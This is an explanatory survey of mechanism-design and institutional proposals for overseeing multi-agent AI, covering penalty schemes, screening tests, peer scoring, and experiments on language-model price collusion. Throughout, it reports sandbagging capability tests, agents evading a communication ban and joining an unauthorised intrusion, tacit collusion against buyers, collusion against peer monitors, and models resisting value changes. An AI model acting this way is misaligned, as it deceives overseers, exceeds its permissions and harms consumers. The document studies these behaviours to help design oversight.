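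The economists accept that widespread use of agents may not be good for everyone. Each job seeker may sensibly have an agent apply to hundreds of firms, but all job seekers could be worse off once the firms are swamped. One of the five economists works for Amazon, which has an interest in how agents shop, though the chapter presents its views as the writers' own. The economists also expect agents to make it easier to verify identity, which is in some tension with the DeepMind group's search for ways to stop one person from posing as many.

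### Danger from the group as a whole

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply market design to the more alarming possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents. AGI means a system that can do any task people routinely do, and no agent in the network would have such broad ability alone. On a small scale, one agent could ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, and then write a financial report that none of the four could have produced by itself. People might not immediately notice if a much larger network of this kind became generally capable, since nobody would have designed it as a whole.

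The group proposes four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Some of the market rules are old economic tools. An agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with redundant material, which makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, but little for adding new, verifiable facts. It would deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task and lose the bond if an overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suspiciously fast.

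Safety checks use computing time, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for agents with a safety certificate, though they admit that the risks of a complex task are often hard to judge beforehand. They would also tie every agent's identity to a legal owner, so that a court has someone to hold responsible.

This plan includes courts and insurers, so it goes beyond a market and partway towards institutions for a society. It also needs central bodies to keep registers and monitor agents. The group warns that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could capture these bodies and use the safeguards against others. It calls for ways to keep the governors honest but offers no specific design, which leaves open Hurwicz's question of who will guard the guardians.

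### A penalty for every breach

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on the DeepMind plan and give it a formal core. They doubt that training alone can make agents safe. A model may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. In a well-known experiment, a program learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. Pierucci and colleagues also fear that a model will set its safety training aside when a harmful act would serve its goal, and that agents which behave well alone will learn to collude.

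Their remedy is to attach a cost to bad behaviour from outside. Let u be an agent's payoff from an action and S the penalty that the institution imposes for it, which is zero if the action is allowed. Then:

payoff under the institution = u − S

If S is larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking a rule while the others keep it, no agent gains by being the only one to break it, so compliance by everyone is an equilibrium.

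Pierucci and colleagues describe this as making compliance a dominant strategy, but their derivation does not show that, because it compares an agent's options only when all the others comply. Suppose a seller who breaks the rules alone gains 10, but each member of a price-fixing group gains 50. A penalty of 40 deters the lone seller but leaves each member of the group a profit of 10. This gap matters because collusion is one of the problems the framework is supposed to solve.

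The derivation also treats the penalty as certain, but a breach can go undetected, as with the bribed official. Suppose a breach gains an agent 10, the penalty is 40, and the chance of detection is p. If the agent keeps the 10 either way and earns nothing extra by complying, then:

expected payoff from the breach = 10 − 40p

An agent that commits the breach loses 10 on average if the detection rate is one in two, and gains 2 if it is one in five. It breaks even at one in four, so an agent that maximises its average payoff is deterred only if the detection rate is higher than that. If overseers catch only one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 100 to deter the agent. They may be unable to collect that much from an agent that has posted a bond of 40 and owns nothing else, as the FCC found with bidders who had little to lose.

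Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence too. Suppose overseers penalise 40 percent of agents that break the rule and, by mistake, 20 percent of those that keep it. An agent then loses 6 on average by breaking the rule and 8 by keeping it. The penalty deters agents only if the first rate exceeds the second by more than 25 percentage points.

Pierucci and colleagues propose administering penalties through a governance graph, a public map of the standings an agent can have and what moves it from one to another. In one version, an agent starts as active, and repeated breaches lead to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Good behaviour can restore its standing. One program compares logs of agents' actions with a published list of rules, and another imposes the listed consequence. The group has tried such a graph in a simulated market where agents chose how much to produce.

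They argue that the graph is easier to check than the agents themselves. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, whereas the designers need to verify the graph only once. But verifying it includes confirming that penalties exceed the gains from breaking the rules. Those gains change as agents become more capable or find new partners, so one check will not be enough.

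The public graph also conflicts with the DeepMind plan, which would keep some triggers for intervention secret so that agents cannot stay just below them. Published rules let agents see the penalty for a breach and let outsiders check that the authority applies the rules as published. With secret triggers, participants have to trust whoever sets them.

### What the penalty assumes about the agent

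Subtracting S from u makes sense only if the agent minds losing S. For a firm that wants money, a fine of 40 cancels a gain of 40. But a software agent that wants to finish a task may care about the credits in its account only as far as they help it finish.

Suppose an agent gives each lost credit one-tenth of the weight it gives each credit gained. Even if overseers catch every breach, a fine of 40 then counts as a loss of only 4, so the agent still gains from a breach worth 10. The calculation also assumes that the agent weighs probabilities, believes the threat, and cares what happens to it after its current task. An agent whose owner will delete it tonight has little reason to avoid being suspended tomorrow.

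The formula already includes the agent's preferences, as u, although Pierucci and colleagues claim that their approach works "regardless of internal preferences". They observe that human institutions rely partly on conscience and concern for reputation, which AI systems may lack, and conclude that AI institutions must rely on formal penalties. But a system that lacks human feelings about reputation may also be indifferent to fines.

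A penalty can still work in two ways even if the agent is indifferent to it. It can fall on the owner, who cares about money and can retrain or replace the agent. Or it can remove the agent's access to tools and markets. But suspension usually comes after the first breach, and it fails if the agent can return under another name. Designing incentives when nobody knows an agent's goals or abilities is a separate theoretical problem.

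The group also suggests training new models to imitate records of agents that behaved well under such institutions. Market rules would then become incentives in training, which might produce models that do respond to penalties. The training would also teach the models any bad behaviour that the monitors had missed.

### Who decides what the agents are for

Penalties enforce a rule but don't show whether the rule is good. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, focuses on penalties but says that agent societies don't simply need more of them. When agents share tools or computing power, some may take too much or contribute too little. Punishing them can make matters worse if one penalty sets off a chain of others and nothing repairs the damage. The paper therefore calls for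 tests of whether penalties are understandable to agents, legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

Of these proposals, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) goes furthest towards institutions that include people. It draws seven principles from research on human organisations and illustrates them using the example of science done by AI agents.

| Principle | How it might work in science done by AI agents |
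|---|---|
| Those who use shared goods help provide them | An agent's operator earns the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their role only if they perform well, and authors can appeal to someone independent |
| Separate tasks stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, apart from how much attention it deserves |
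| Judgements are diverse and independent | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing one another's |
| Criticism leads to correction | Journals reward replication and revise published claims |
| People set the direction | People choose the research goals, and agents choose the methods |
| Institutions learn | Researchers compare different rules and revise them |

The sixth principle distinguishes what a group of agents can achieve from whether it pursues purposes that people have set. Törnberg insists on testing these separately, because a rule that makes agents more productive may also make them harder to control. An experiment can show whether agents kept to a goal, but not whether the people who set the goal had the right to do so. In his view, those people must be accountable to everyone the agents affect. This is the problem of the accepted objective again,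 and he offers no procedure for solving it.

Törnberg presents his principles as hypotheses. He would test them by giving matched groups of agents the same models and tasks but different rules, and comparing the results, which researchers can rarely do with human societies. He has also started MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles, and he declares that this gives him a stake in the approach.

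His opening example shows how difficult such design may be. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test were supposed to work in isolation, under a rule against communication. They found a way to communicate anyway, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed their own conventions and division of labour. About 700 then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode is strong evidence that group behaviour matters, but it only weakly supports the claim that better institutions would have prevented the intrusion.

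### Do institutions need well-behaved agents?

These proposals share the criticism that existing safety work mostly prepares a single model to deal with its users. Even if that succeeds, many such models may do harm together, as the hospitals did with their early offers. Pierucci and colleagues add that training gives a model a norm, which is a standard of behaviour with no stated consequence for breaking it, and that an institution adds the consequence. Tomašev and colleagues think regulating dealings that people can observe may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of one powerful system.

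One objection is that institutions work only if most agents are already well behaved. The penalty example shows why this might be true even if agents respond perfectly to incentives. Suppose 1,000 agents share a market, every breach leaves a trace, and overseers can investigate 100 breaches a day. If 200 agents break the rules on the same day, the overseers catch half of them. Each rule-breaker then loses 10 on average, so the agents go back to complying. If 500 break the rules, the overseers catch only one in five. Each rule-breaker then gains 2 on average, so more agents join in and the chance of detection falls further. The turning point is 400 rule-breakers, where agents neither gain nor lose on average by breaking the rules. The same rules and penalty can therefore sustain order or fail to restore it, depending on how many agents comply at the start.

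Tomašev and colleagues largely accept the reply. They write that the agents in their market "must all be individually aligned" and require them to meet safety standards before entering. The other layers are meant to catch what those standards miss. If each of four layers independently misses one dangerous act in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if a shared weakness makes all four miss the same acts, one in ten gets through. Törnberg notes that agents which look separate may share a model and its systematic errors, so the true rate may sometimes be closer to one in ten.

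Pierucci and colleagues reject the reply because they want an institution that works whatever goals its agents have. The example suggests a position between the two, in which an institution can work with a fair number of selfish agents, as auctions and school systems do, provided that breaches stay rare enough for the overseers to keep up. The overseers must also be reliable. These markets move so fast that many overseers would have to be AI systems, and one built on the same model as the agents it judges might miss exactly the breaches they are inclined to commit.

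## Incentive theory for agents whose goals and abilities are unknown

The penalty formula, u − S, helps only an overseer who knows roughly what an agent stands to gain by breaking a rule. That gain depends on what the agent wants and what it can do. Developers of AI systems often know neither, because both emerge from training. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out what a designer can achieve without this knowledge. Their paper is preliminary and theoretical, and its examples are deliberately simple.

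### What the designer does not know

In the painting auction, Ana's type was a single number, the value she put on the painting. The auctioneer knew that all she could do was hand in a bid. Bergemann and colleagues give an AI agent's type four parts: the actions it can take, its payoff from each action in each state of the world, its belief about how likely each state is, and the information it will receive before it acts. The payoff describes the agent's alignment, and the actions and information describe its capability.

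The AI agent also acts after it reports, for example by writing code or spending money, whereas a pupil has nothing more to do once she has submitted her list of schools. The mechanism can therefore reward or forbid these actions.

A report here can be anything the designer observes before deciding how to use the agent, such as a statement, a test score, a proposed action or a record from a trial period. An agent that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test, is therefore misreporting its ability.

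An agent can hide an ability but not fake one. It can fail a hacking test on purpose, but it can't pass one without knowing how to break into a computer. Ana, by contrast, could overstate her value as easily as understate it. In the model, one type can claim to be another only if it can pass every test the other can pass. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied mechanisms with such partly verifiable reports in 1986.

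This protection covers only ability, since a hostile agent may be able to imitate a friendly one. It also depends on good tests, because an agent that has memorised the answers or can fool the grader might pass without having the ability.

### Honesty and obedience together

The original revelation principle lets designers consider only mechanisms in which participants report honestly. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version for agents that also act. If a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, another mechanism can achieve the same outcome by having the agent honestly report its type, receive a recommendation it can carry out, and follow it. The recommendation can be a plan for several situations, because an agent often learns the details of a task only after starting. For example, a coding agent might be told to repair a small fault but to stop if the repair would affect customers'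 data.

A designer who checks honesty and obedience separately can miss a danger. Suppose a company gives agents access to its network only if they fail a hacking test, and tells those agents to do nothing there but read files. A capable agent gains 1 from its work off the network, nothing from reading files, and 5 from breaking into the company's systems.

If the agent passes the test, it cannot reach the network, so it gains 1. If it fails on purpose and then follows instructions, it gains nothing. Neither lying alone nor disobeying alone benefits the agent. But if it fails on purpose and then breaks in, it gains 5. The rules also have to prevent the agent from gaining by doing both.

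### Correcting a bias

Suppose an agent chooses the share a of a budget to spend on a repair. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent learns it. The user's payoff is −(a − θ)², so large errors hurt her much more than small ones. The agent's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², where b is its bias towards spending. Without restrictions, it chooses a = θ + b. If θ is 0.5 and b is 0.3, it spends 0.8 of the budget.

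If the user could find out θ afterwards, she could penalise any other choice. Even if she never learns θ, she can charge the agent in proportion to what it spends, by adding a reward of −2ba. The agent's total payoff is then:

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² − 2bθ − b²

The last two terms do not depend on a, so the agent's best choice is a = θ. In the example, the charge is 0.6 per unit of spending, and the agent's choice moves from 0.8 to 0.5.

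The user has to know b to set this charge. If she imposes it on an unbiased agent, the agent spends 0.2 instead of 0.5, which is as far from the right share as the biased agent was.

Asking the agent for its bias does not solve the problem, even if she offers a bonus for admitting it. When θ is 0.5, the biased agent loses 0.39 by being honest: 0.09 from spending less than it would like and 0.30 from the charge. The bonus must therefore be at least 0.39. But an unbiased agent that falsely claims to be biased loses only 0.21, so it would take the bonus too. Averaging over all values of θ leads to the same contradiction.

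Before bonuses, the two agents lose a total of 0.39 if both are honest and 0.21 if they swap reports. Bonuses cannot make honesty the better choice for both, because both totals would include the same two bonuses. Bergemann and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test by applying it to longer chains of swaps and adding a similar check for obedience.

A user who cannot learn the bias can still limit spending. If every agent can take every action, and the possible biases are not too large, one limit for all agents does at least as well as any menu of permissions from which they could choose. The best limit is:

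1 − √(average of b²)

If half the agents have a bias of 0.3 and the rest have none, the best limit is about 0.79. The average of b² equals the square of the average bias plus the variance, which measures how uncertain the user is about the bias. She should therefore give more freedom to agents whose bias she knows more precisely, even if their average bias is the same.

### Tests that an agent can fail on purpose

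Screening can work better when agents differ in ability. Bergemann and colleagues consider agents whose ability is the largest action they can take. The designer knows how bias varies with ability, but not each agent's ability. She tests each agent and sets its spending limit based on its score.

If she knew an agent's type, she would set the limit at 1 − b, or set no limit if the agent could not spend that much anyway. For a bias of 0.4, the limit would be 0.6. It would restrict the agent whenever θ was above 0.2, and the right share in those cases averages 0.6.

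| | Weaker agent (ability 0.8) | Stronger agent (ability 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, if abler agents are less biased | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Best limit in that case | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Bias, if abler agents are more biased | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Best limit in that case | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If more capable agents are less biased, the more capable agent has no reason to fail the test, because failing would give it a tighter limit. The less capable agent would prefer the looser limit but cannot pass. The designer does as well as if she had known both types. She still does not get a = θ, because biased agents overspend whenever the limit does not stop them.

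If abler agents are more biased, the stronger agent fails the test on purpose to get a limit of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The designer's best option is then to set one limit for everyone, which she could have done without the test. That limit is about 0.71 if the two kinds of agent are equally common.

Both results hold for a continuous range of abilities, provided that bias consistently rises or consistently falls with ability. If agents of medium ability are the most biased, the designer can set the same limit for many of them and relax it for those that prove very capable.

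In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published policies that tied deployment to tests of dangerous capabilities, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In this incentive model, tighter limits for higher scores give an able, biased agent a reason to score low. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models did worse on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A low score is therefore poor evidence of safety unless testers can detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), though this is not an argument for weaker safeguards. Some researchers try to expose hidden abilities by adding a little noise to a model's internal workings.

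The theory does not predict whether more capable systems will be more or less biased. The designer has to know this relationship beforehand, and it is one of the things AI safety researchers most want to find out.

### When each agent serves its own user

An unbiased agent can still contribute to a bad result. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who each delegate to one agent. It distinguishes control (whether an agent serves its own user) from cooperation (whether the agents do well together). Either can fail because of the agents' goals or their abilities.

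Suppose two users each get 99 if their agents share a resource and 1 if both agents grab it. If only one agent grabs it, its user gets 100 and the other gets nothing. An agent that serves its user perfectly will grab the resource whatever the other agent does, because 100 is more than 99 and 1 is more than nothing. Both users end up with 1. Sourbut and colleagues proved that agents that serve their users perfectly can leave them with almost none of the possible benefit, even when the game has only one equilibrium.

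They also used measures of the agents' alignment and ability to derive an upper bound on users' losses. Their experiments used small, randomly generated games, in which alignment was much easier to estimate from data than ability. The bound helps diagnose why a group of agents does badly, but it does not provide incentives that would make the group do better.

### Using agents to check one another

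A group of agents also gives the designer an extra source of information, because what one agent knows may help predict what another will report. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with a small example, adapted here to software. Two agents inspect a program that is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, both see a green light. If it is faulty, one of them, chosen at random, sees a red light and the other sees green. The designer wants both agents to approve the program only if it is safe, but each agent always prefers to approve.

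An agent that sees red knows that the other saw green. An agent that sees green thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too. The designer can score each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agent's report:

score = 2 × (probability given to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities)

Multiplied by 9 to give whole numbers, the scores are:

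| | Other agent reports green | Other agent reports red |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports green | 7 | 1 |
| Agent reports red | 9 | −9 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw red gets 9 by telling the truth and 7 by lying, and an agent that saw green expects 5 from telling the truth and 3 from lying. To keep the agents from approving anyway, the mechanism allows only the recommended action and subtracts any private gain the agent would get from it.

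Honesty is better by 2 in both cases, and the designer can multiply the scores to outweigh any other reason to lie. If lying were worth 100 to an agent, she would multiply them by more than 50.

The general result requires at least two agents and a finite number of types, each with different beliefs about the other agents. If rewards are free and unlimited, the designer can implement any rule that asks agents only for actions they are able to take, even without assuming that agents cannot fake abilities.

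The result builds on a theorem about auctions that Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean published in 1988. In an ordinary auction, Ana keeps some of the gain because the seller does not know her value. Suppose now that she values the painting at either 10 or 6, and that Ben's value, which is also either high or low, has a two-thirds chance of matching hers. Her value is therefore a clue to his. If Ana reports a low value, the seller attaches a bet to her report. She receives 5 if Ben also reports a low value and pays 10 if he reports a high one.

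If Ana's value really is low, she breaks even on the bet on average. If her value is high and she reports a low one, she expects to lose 5 on the bet, more than the 4 she could save on the price. The seller can therefore charge her the full value she reports, and she expects to gain nothing from the sale.

Real sellers rarely manage anything like this. Ana would have to accept a possible loss of 10 on a painting worth 6 to her, and the seller would have to know exactly what each type of bidder believes. If different types have similar beliefs, the bets must be very large. In the software example, if the beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the designer would have to multiply the scores by more than 55,000 to outweigh a gain of 100 from lying.

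Bergemann and colleagues therefore call their result a benchmark for what scoring agents against one another could achieve under ideal conditions. They would like mechanisms that depend less on the details of beliefs. They argue that one of the conditions is easier to meet with AI, because a reward can be just a number and increasing it need not cost anything. But, as with fines, a larger number deters lying only if the agent responds to it.

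Collusion is another weakness. When the program is faulty, the agents' scores total 10 if they report honestly, but 14 if both report green and so approve the program. Two copies of one model that cared about their combined score would both report green. The paper leaves preventing collusion to future work. It cites an experiment by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in which training based on a related scoring method restored most of the accuracy that a language model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive.

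Another design charges agents for disagreeing with each other and needs only modest rewards. Suppose two agents make the spending decision separately, one with a bias of 0.3 and the other with a bias of −0.3. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite but not how large they are. If she charges each agent 4.5 times the square of the difference between their choices, they choose 0.53 and 0.47 when the right answer is 0.5. A higher charge would bring both choices closer to 0.5. But the charge does not correct a bias that the agents share. If both had a bias of 0.3, they would both choose 0.8 and pay nothing.

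### How much to tell an agent

A designer who doubts that rewards will work can instead limit what the agent influences. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study an AI adviser that is either completely aligned with the designer or completely hostile. The designer decides how much patient information to give it.

Suppose a treatment helps 40 percent of patients and harms the rest. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient it helps and loses 1 for each it harms, so without advice she treats nobody. She then gives the AI a patient attribute that 40 percent of patients have, without knowing how it relates to the treatment. At best, the patients with the attribute are exactly those the treatment helps and the AI says so, which gains her an average of 0.4 across all patients.

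A hostile AI could instead claim that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. The claim fits what the designer knows, because two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent. She would treat the wrong 60 percent and lose 0.6 per patient.

She can reduce the danger by choosing an attribute that just under 20 percent of patients have. The AI can then no longer persuade her to treat everyone else, because at least half of those patients would have to need treatment, and that would be more than 40 percent of all patients.

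| Share of patients the attribute picks out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| No attribute | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The calculation assumes that the attribute is as useful as possible if the AI is aligned and as easy to misuse as possible if it is hostile. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems and repeated decisions for later work. Their safeguard limits the damage without having to change the AI's behaviour, so it could work on a system that ignores rewards. But it requires a person to make the final decision and reliable data to check the advice against.

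### What the models hold fixed

These models are static, but real agents work through long series of steps. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a designer can treat the whole series as one large action, but the best rules may then be hard to compute. She may also want to change the rules after seeing the agent's first steps.

The theory assumes that the designer is committed to the published rules and so will not exploit what agents reveal. When more capable agents are less biased, screening works because agents that pass the harder test receive more freedom. But if the developer retrains any model that reveals a surprising ability, an agent that expects this has a reason to fail the test, regardless of the published rules. Unlike Ana, who could walk away from an auctioneer who exploited her bid, an AI model cannot easily leave its developer.

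The problem can arise even if an agent doesn't understand any of this. If developers retrain models only when they detect misconduct, the models that remain in use may be those that misbehave where nobody checks.

The theory also assumes stable preferences. The charge of 0.6 per unit works because the agent's bias stays at 0.3 while the charge applies. A reward delivered through further training may change the bias, which would make the old charge wrong. Bergemann and colleagues treat preferences as a compact description of consistent behaviour, and accept that it may hold only for a particular set of instructions. In that case, a designer would have to measure the bias again whenever a user gave the agent a different task, and only experiments can show how much the bias changes.

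## How AI agents behave in designed markets and games

A charge that corrects an agent's bias works only if the agent has consistent preferences and takes the charge into account. Researchers have begun to test such assumptions by putting language models, which underlie most current AI agents, into small simulated markets and games. The agents usually respond to rules, though often not as theory predicts. They also coordinate in settings where the designer needs them to compete.

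### Consistent choices

An agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it doesn't, no payoff formula describes its preferences, and a designer cannot work out which reward would change its behaviour.

Pierucci and colleagues summarise two studies of whether language models choose as if they had consistent preferences. In one, researchers gave models many choices between pairs of outcomes and looked for a set of values, one per outcome, that would explain the choices. Such values fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also came closer to treating a gamble as worth the average of its possible results, as any calculation of an expected penalty assumes. In the other study, Seror gave about forty models moral dilemmas with varying trade-offs. At least one model from each major provider chose as if it had fairly stable moral preferences, but this is little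 evidence about the other models.

Even consistent preferences can cause problems for a designer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, discounted the future hyperbolically, which means that a short delay mattered much more to it if the delay started now than if it started later. Suppose an agent divides every reward by 1 + 0.2 × the number of days it must wait. It prefers 10 today to 11 tomorrow, because 11 ÷ 1.2 is about 9.2, but it prefers 11 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days. Such an agent may plan to obey a rule and then break it when the gain is immediate and the penalty comes later. The same study found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. All these results come from hypothetical questions, so they are weak evidence of how a model would act when its choices have consequences.

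### Rules that make cooperation pay

CoopEval, a set of experiments presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tests how language models act under different rules. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes the experiments, in which Tewolde and his collaborators had six models play one another in five games. Most of the games resemble the game in which two agents can share a resource or grab it. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. CoopEval scores the results on a scale where 0 is the outcome when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is full cooperation.

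| Rule added to the game | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| The same agents meet repeatedly | 0.59 |
| Agents meet new partners and see their recent behaviour | 0.32 |
| Agents also see the history of those partners' past partners | 0.23 |
| Agents may let a mediator act for them | 0.70 |
| Agents may sign contracts that make payments depend on actions | 0.80 |

A contract changes the incentives directly. Suppose the agents in the resource game agree that anyone who grabs must pay the other 2. Sharing then becomes a dominant strategy. If the other agent shares, grabbing now yields 98 instead of 100, which is less than the 99 from sharing. If the other agent grabs, sharing now yields 2 instead of nothing, which is more than the 1 from grabbing.

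In theory, all the rules in the table can do equally well. Tewolde and his collaborators proved that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each kind of rule has an equilibrium that reaches that outcome. The models found some of these equilibria much more easily than others. Tewolde suggests this is because contracts state the new incentives openly, whereas an agent has to work out what a partner's history implies. Giving agents more history lowered their score. Similarly, in Li's experiments with people, bidders came closer to the best strategy in the clock auction than in the equivalent sealed one. CoopEval tried only one or two versions of each rule, so a better reputation system might rank higher.

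The researchers also calculated what would happen if users switched to whichever models earned most. With no added rule, the score fell to 0.02, because users abandoned GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated unprompted. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose above 0.99. Newer models consistently acted selfishly in a single round without added rules, whether or not they reasoned at length first. In this respect they are closer than GPT-4o to the self-interested participants economists assume, so designers have more reason to get the rules right.

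In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told agents how similar they were to their partners. Agents cooperated more when the reported similarity was higher, and the effect was nearly the same whether the figure came from a meaningful test or was random. Agents can therefore respond strongly to information that should not affect them, much as people did in the school experiments.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

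The CoopEval score counts only the players' payoffs, and cooperation among sellers usually harms buyers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers, each making a slightly different product at a cost of 1. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the others' prices, all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 per round. If they acted as one monopolist, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each of them with 0.08. High prices therefore tend to last only if sellers expect rivals to respond to a price cut. Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high by watching one another, without any agreement.

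In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that prices set by language models in a two-seller market quickly settled above the competitive level. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, saw the last 100 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a machine, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

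How high the agents set their prices depended on wording that a user might think harmless. One version of the instructions repeated the profit goal, while the other added that undercutting the competitor usually means selling more. Agents with the first version charged higher prices and earned almost as much as a monopolist, though they could already state, when asked, that lower prices attract customers. Both versions set the same goal, so an agent's goal is not enough to predict its behavior. A regulator would also struggle to say which wording to forbid.

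To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5 percent of a monopolist's margin over cost. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The agents' written plans therefore affected their behaviour, and fear of a price war was part of the reason for high prices, though probably not all of it, because the effect was small.

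Most of these data come from GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, so they are old by AI standards. But Fish and colleagues report in a 2026 version of the paper that the results also hold for GPT-5.2. They found similar behaviour in first-price auctions. Honest bidding is not a dominant strategy in those auctions, so this result does not show whether language models would report honestly to a strategy-proof mechanism.

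### Sellers that run on different models

Real competitors may buy their pricing software from different companies, and collusion might be harder between different models. Lee tested this with the cheapest current model from each of four developers, limiting how much each model reasoned before answering. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. In the table, 0 percent means competitive profits and 100 percent means monopoly profits.

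| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Share of the monopoly gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Many customers bought nothing, and those who did buy paid more than a cartel would have charged. A regulator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this for competition. Some Gemini sellers made a related mistake. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there, which left each firm with less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.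 An agent with a clear goal can thus fail to notice that it is falling short, which makes its response to a fine or reward harder to predict.

Mixed markets were not statistically significantly more competitive on average than single-model markets. The market with one of each model did look more competitive, but Lee ran seven such comparisons, and none remains significant after a correction for the number of tests. There is much stronger evidence that the models differ from one another, with clearly more collusive results for Claude and Gemini than for DeepSeek and GPT.

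Lee also found that in mixed markets, Gemini held the highest prices of the three models that tended to settle but earned the least, because the others charged slightly less and took its customers. A court that punished the firm whose software raised the price might therefore miss the firm that profited.

### A written ban and a schedule of fines

Pierucci and colleagues tested whether their governance graph, with its published penalties, can stop collusion. In their test market, two firms choose how much of two goods to produce, and more output lowers the price. In earlier experiments with this market, language models learned to divide it, each leaving one good mostly to the other.

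The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules, and in the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs that firms were dividing it and applied a published schedule of warnings, fines and suspensions. The fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, and a firm could earn credits by returning to competitive behaviour. Each condition had 90 runs, using small models from 2025, alone and in pairs: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

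| | No rules | Written ban | Published fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. Fines reduced the score for all three models and all three pairs. This is the most direct evidence so far that rules backed by penalties can change how a group of agents behaves when an instruction does not.

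This result is weaker evidence that the fines made the market competitive, because the program imposed them when output became too concentrated or firms specialised too much, and the researchers calculated the collusion score from the same two measures. A firm could lower its score by producing a little more of the other good, even if buyers hardly benefited. Profits fell by 16 percent, but part of that fall was money paid in fines. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

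The published schedule also did not deter the agents in advance. The program acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in all. The agents seem to have changed course after warnings and fines, which is acceptable in a market with many rounds but would not help where a single breach could be disastrous.

The firms facing fines also received a notice every round about their standing and how to improve it, while those under the ban received only a fixed text. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of regular feedback. Sending the same notices without the fines would separate them, and would help show whether fines affect the agents' behavior at all.

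### Sharing with people under competition

In the experiments so far, the rules could not change which agents took part. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) removes this restriction to study whether agents that serve people can survive competition from agents that don't. Its simulated economy has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A barley farm and a hops farm must trade to make beer. Each then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

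An AI agent runs each farm according to a constitution, a short list of written principles that its trading partners can read. Every round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them. The farms that invest most win most of the new farms, which inherit their constitutions. Each farm also has a one in four chance that its agent will rewrite a principle, using only the farm's latest results. Competition works against generosity, because a farm that gives away half its beer expands half as fast as one that keeps everything.

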